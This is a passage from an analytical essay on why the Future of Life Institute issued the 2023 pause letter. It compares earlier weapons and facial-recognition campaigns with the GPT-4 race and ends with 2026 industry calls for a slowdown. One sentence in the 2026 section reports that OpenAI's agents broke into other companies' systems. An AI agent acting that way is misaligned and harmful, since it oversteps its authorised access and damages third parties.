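4. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the race between companies would have produced the letter without any earlier campaign. In that case, signatories should give recent events as their reason, whether or not they had ever campaigned about weapons.

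Several of these explanations could be true at once. The race might explain the letter's date, for example, and FLI's experience might explain how it collected so many well-known names so fast. But the organisers can't have been both encouraged and without optimism, so it matters what they expected. Statements from before 22 March 2023 are the best evidence, because once it was clear that no laboratory would pause, everyone involved had a reason to say they had never expected a pause.

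### Before the letter

Max Tegmark was the most hopeful of the organisers, at least about weapons. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, recorded around the start of 2021, he said some people had told him to give up on stopping autonomous weapons. He answered by pointing to the ban on biological weapons, then almost fifty years old. FLI had given an award to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons. Meselson told Tegmark that a 1% chance of catching a cheat is usually enough for a treaty to work.

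That sounds far too low, but it can work if cheating brings little benefit. Suppose a state gains something if it cheats secretly and loses something if its rival finds out. With a chance p of discovery, cheating is a bad bet on average when

loss ÷ gain > (1 − p) ÷ p.

If the chance of being caught is 1%, the loss from being caught has to be more than 99 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Tegmark gave the example of a treaty between China and the United States banning fully autonomous drones. China would gain little by developing them in secret, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while exposure would embarrass it and set off a full-scale American programme. An AI laboratory that trained a better model during a pause might gain billions of dollars, and it is hard to think of a penalty 99 times as large. Large training runs are easier to detect, and if the chance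 of being caught is 50%, the loss only has to exceed the gain. Still, Tegmark's reason for optimism about weapons treaties did not carry over very well to AI companies.

In the same interview he warned that an "out of control arms race" in autonomous weapons was about to either start or stop. Two years later FLI described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". The shared phrase suggests that he thought of both problems in similar terms, but it is too common to prove a connection.

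Stuart Russell was more discouraged. In his spring 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and small meetings of experts "have all yielded little progress so far". He expected diplomats to turn to the UN General Assembly, which had adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a consensus-based body failed to. He also wanted the computer science profession to reject autonomous weapons, as chemists had rejected chemical weapons. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 400,000 members, was working on a position, and Russell was setting up a task force at another professional society.

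Russell gave another interview at a military AI conference in The Hague in mid-February 2023, five weeks before the date on the pause letter. He told Zeta Alpha, an AI company, that the war in Ukraine had made progress in Geneva "ridiculously hard". Russia kept trying to shut the talks down, and the United States would not trust China to keep to a ban.

Two of Russell's arguments in that interview are close to ones that FLI or Tegmark later made about AI in general. One was that people were discussing the ethics of using these weapons when they should be deciding whether to let them exist. In the pause letter, FLI similarly asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" at all. Russell's other argument was that nobody could stop the software from spreading, but manufacturers could check who was buying quadcopters by the million. Seven months later Tegmark told Albergotti that sellers of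 AI chips should run similar checks on their biggest customers. Tegmark need not have got the idea from Russell, since banks already had to identify their customers and Russell's own model was the treaty on chemical weapons, but anyone who had worked on arms control would already have known it.

All this gives some support to the explanation based on Geneva. Russell was frustrated with consensus before the letter, and FLI had written that month of "gradually sidelining" Geneva. But he did not expect quick results elsewhere. He pointed out in The Hague that scientists had discussed how to verify the nuclear test ban for two decades before there was a treaty. It seems unlikely that he then expected every leading laboratory to agree on a verifiable halt within weeks.

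### What the organisers said that spring

FLI publicly presented a pause as possible. It wrote in the letter that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies and added, "We can do so here." This is the best evidence that past restraint encouraged the organisers, but their examples came from biology and eugenics, not from the campaigns involving Google, KAIST or Amazon.

In the newsletter that announced the letter, Akhil included an item on why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition "are relevant today". Scientists who had worked on the American atomic bomb wrote both documents in 1945 to try to keep their government from using it on Japanese cities without warning, but they failed. If FLI saw these scientists as a model, it was probably thinking more about their duty to speak up than their chances of success.

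Yoshua Bengio is a good test case because he had signed the weapons letter, the KAIST boycott letter and the letter to Amazon. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he signed the pause letter to alert the public. By his own account, he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. All of the narrow successes had already happened by then, but the technology changed over the following year.

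Russell sounded more hopeful after the letter than before it. Asked on the World Economic Forum's podcast whether there had been a pause, he said it was "up for debate". He pointed out that China had announced rules that would require chatbots to give true information, which no large language model could reliably do. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the US Senate, was planning strict regulation, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. Russell was reading these early announcements generously, and he admitted he did not know whether the letter had influenced China.

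Russell also suggested that governments start by banning AI systems from impersonating people. He called this a "gateway drug", because politicians who passed one easy rule would realise that they could regulate the industry. This follows the encouragement explanation, in which a narrow success makes a broader one look possible, but Russell was describing a success that had yet to happen. He thought technology companies had "browbeaten" governments for decades, so he presumably didn't think that the halts on facial recognition had already given politicians this confidence.

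He also argued, in a *Guardian* article of 2 April, that governments must step in if large technology firms refuse to see the risks. CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, summarised the article in a post titled *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023).

### What they said later

Tegmark said in September 2023, when it was convenient to say so, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His statement is still believable because it matches what many signatories were saying that spring. In March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likewise thought the organisers probably meant the letter as a "conversation starter", and he called the problem one of collective action (Fortune, 2023).

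Tegmark took his models of regulation from medicine and biology. He told Albergotti that America needed an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, and that governments already restricted research on dangerous viruses. When Albergotti objected that there had been a lab leak anyway, Tegmark said this showed the need for stronger rules. He wanted each government to control its own companies before negotiating with the others. This would avoid the main problem in Geneva, since no foreign government could block the first step, though he doesn't seem to have given Geneva as his reason.

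FLI's Anthony Aguirre soon put his hopes in governments too. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that he was "pretty hopeful" about the AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold. He thought China's approval process for chatbots proved that a government could slow down the release of AI if it wanted to. He called the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had got from AI companies "not nearly up to the task".

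In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". If he had based his hopes on Maven and Rekognition, he would have had to change his mind to write this. But FLI had asked governments to intervene from the start, so he may only have been giving up on a voluntary pause, the less likely half of the plan.

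In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast (2025), Aguirre said FLI's positions on autonomous and nuclear weapons had been "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies" than the pause letter was. He was speaking two years after the letter, but this difference is a plausible reason why a good record on narrow issues would not have made FLI confident about a pause.

He also remembered that in its early years FLI could bring the heads of many AI laboratories together in one room, "smiling and agreeing with each other". By 2025 they were bitter rivals. FLI may have come to believe that laboratories would like to slow down more because of those meetings than because of any campaign, but this is a guess.

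### The signatories' reasons

The most detailed evidence on signatories is *Why They're Worried*, which Struckman and Kupiec wrote for an MIT course in the spring of 2023. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They asked each for a half-hour interview and offered two short forms to anyone too busy. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%, and spoke to 21 people.

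Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Some liked the idea, including an anonymous respondent who struggled to think of any time in history when a six-month cooling-off period would not have improved how people adopted a technology. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates was among those who rejected it, and he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

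Struckman and Kupiec found that people signed in order to reach three groups:

- Some wanted to help developers who felt trapped by competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought the companies had no wish to destroy the world but didn't trust each other enough to stop. A public letter could give a cautious company an excuse.
- Others had regulators in mind. Perilli thought that nothing else would have attracted so much attention from them, or from the media.
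- Many wanted the public to pay attention. Baeza-Yates signed because the famous names made an impact likely. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he'd be happy if people noticed the risks "even if the moratorium failed". James Koppel, who feared extinction, would do a lot to convince one more person to take AI risk seriously.

None of the people quoted gave an earlier AI campaign as a reason for signing. Moshe Vardi called the pause letter the "first public statement from many tech leaders" that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Many technology leaders had signed the weapons letter in 2015, but that letter was about military use, and Vardi apparently didn't see it as a forerunner.

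The subjects of the earlier campaigns did come up. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried that countries would use these models in war and start an arms race. He, Vardi and an anonymous respondent mentioned regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president who had not signed the letter, expressed the clearest regret about facial recognition. He said his team had been excited to publish a facial recognition system in 2015 and had not imagined government agencies using it to harm citizens.

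The study has serious limits, several of which Struckman and Kupiec admit. It had not been peer reviewed. They left out people who declined to sign, contacted only those whose addresses they could find, and deliberately included many from MIT. The quarter who replied may have been the ones with doubts to explain. The interviews took place after the letter came out, when it was already fairly clear that no pause was coming, so even these answers are partly hindsight. People asked about the letter and their worries also had no particular reason to bring up Maven or KAIST.

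More importantly, these people signed the letter but did not organise it, so FLI could have been optimistic even if they were not. But if prominent researchers had generally thought the narrow successes made a pause realistic, at least a few of the 37 would probably have said so.

### GPT-4 and the race

Nearly all the reasons signatories gave journalists that week concerned recent events. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quoted Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who was not worried about extinction and didn't agree with everything in the letter. He signed because people had barely had time to learn how others might misuse ChatGPT before OpenAI upgraded it. An engineer at a large technology company had been using GPT-4 since its release and wanted time to think about policy.

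The race had begun shortly before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, added OpenAI's technology to Bing, and its chief executive announced that "a race starts today". Google had kept its own language models from the public for ethical reasons, but now declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot called Bard. FLI complained about an AI arms race in its February newsletter, before GPT-4 came out, and Struckman and Kupiec write that it was approaching researchers weeks before it published the letter. GPT-4 had been public for only 15 days when the letter appeared. So the race probably moved FLI to act, and GPT-4 provided a threshold for the pause and a good moment to publish.

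Wired also quoted a version of the letter that described GPT-5 as "currently-being-trained". The final text leaves out those words, and OpenAI told Wired it was not training GPT-5. The mistake suggests the organisers were worried about a particular model they thought was coming.

This account explains the date of the letter, Bengio's change of mind and the signatures of people who had never campaigned on anything, but it explains less well why the letter came from FLI. Many other people were alarmed by the same events. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Center for AI and Digital Policy and signed the letter, was preparing a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. FLI chose an open letter because it had organised several, and it already knew Russell, Bengio and Elon Musk. The weapons campaign was part of that experience, along with FLI's conferences and research grants.

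### What the earlier results implied

Even if nobody at FLI reasoned from the earlier cases, it is worth asking whether those cases should have made a pause look achievable.

| Case | What had to stop | Who could stop it | What stopping cost | Whether others could step in | Result by March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | Making and using autonomous weapons | States, by consensus | A possible military advantage | Yes, any state outside a treaty | No treaty |
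| Project Maven | Google's work on drone footage | Google | A small contract, and perhaps larger ones later | Yes, and Palantir did | Google had left; Maven continued |
| KAIST | Any work on autonomous weapons | KAIST | Almost nothing | Yes | KAIST had given an assurance |
| Facial recognition | Sales to US police | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, each alone | Very few customers | Yes, and smaller suppliers already had most of the market | Halts in force; police still buying elsewhere |
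| Pause letter | Training systems beyond GPT-4 | All the leading laboratories, or governments | The next product | Yes, which would defeat the purpose | Just published |

Campaigners won when one organisation could stop on its own without giving up much. In every case, other organisations could take over the work, but that mattered much less to people who wanted Google out of military work than it would have to supporters of a pause. The Geneva talks are the closest match to a pause in the table, because many parties had to agree to give up something valuable, and those talks had failed.

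An organiser who studied this record should therefore have been pessimistic about a general pause. The narrow successes did show that technology companies respond to embarrassment and to their own staff. But FLI had few supporters inside the laboratories, and the companies had far more at stake than a police contract. Fortune reported that Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable".

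FLI may also have learned only part of the lesson of the CCW talks in Geneva. It went around the diplomats and tried to act before more powerful systems existed, but it called for a pause that included "all key actors", which gave each of them something close to the veto that states have in the CCW.

The signs of low expectations best fit the view that the campaigns supplied contacts and know-how but no optimism. They don't prove it, because people sometimes ask for things they think necessary without considering the odds. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave a harsher explanation, telling Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the AI developers whose help they needed. But if the aim was to start a public argument, annoying some developers may have been acceptable.

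### The company heads' calls in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Of the four, only Musk had signed the pause letter. Hassabis had said in 2023 that a moratorium would not help, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance.

Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also let the government block risky training. A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

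That wait is two to three months, shorter than the six FLI had asked for, but it could apply again with each big advance. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but his plan is a form of general restraint because its limits depend on how capable a model is, not on who uses it.

The company heads came to support a general slowdown while the narrow campaigns were losing, which counts against the idea that narrow successes make general restraint look achievable. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and in 2026 both Google and OpenAI signed deals with the Pentagon over their employees' objections. In Geneva, Russia and the United States were still resisting a treaty. Support for a slowdown grew after AI companies began to automate their own research and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. This looks much more like 2023, when new capabilities and competition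 alarmed people who had not been ready to sign anything a year earlier.

Amodei's proposals are also closer to the pause letter than to any narrow campaign. In that letter, FLI asked for outside audits, new regulators and, if the laboratories would not stop, a government moratorium. The title of Amodei's essay recalls *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company employees that he signed in July.

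A dispute over issues similar to those in the narrow campaigns may have pushed Amodei towards general rules by showing how badly voluntary restraint can work. In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, while OpenAI signed its own deal. Amodei may have concluded that a company that restrains itself alone will suffer for it, and that only a law can bind its rivals too.

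Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable for some of the plan, since a rich laboratory can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. It is less reasonable for the waiting period, which would delay whichever company had just built the strongest model, often Anthropic itself.

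Campaigners against Maven and Rekognition seldom faced this accusation, because they were asking companies to give up customers. Microsoft came closest to inviting it in 2020, when it called for a national law on facial recognition while it had no police customers to lose.
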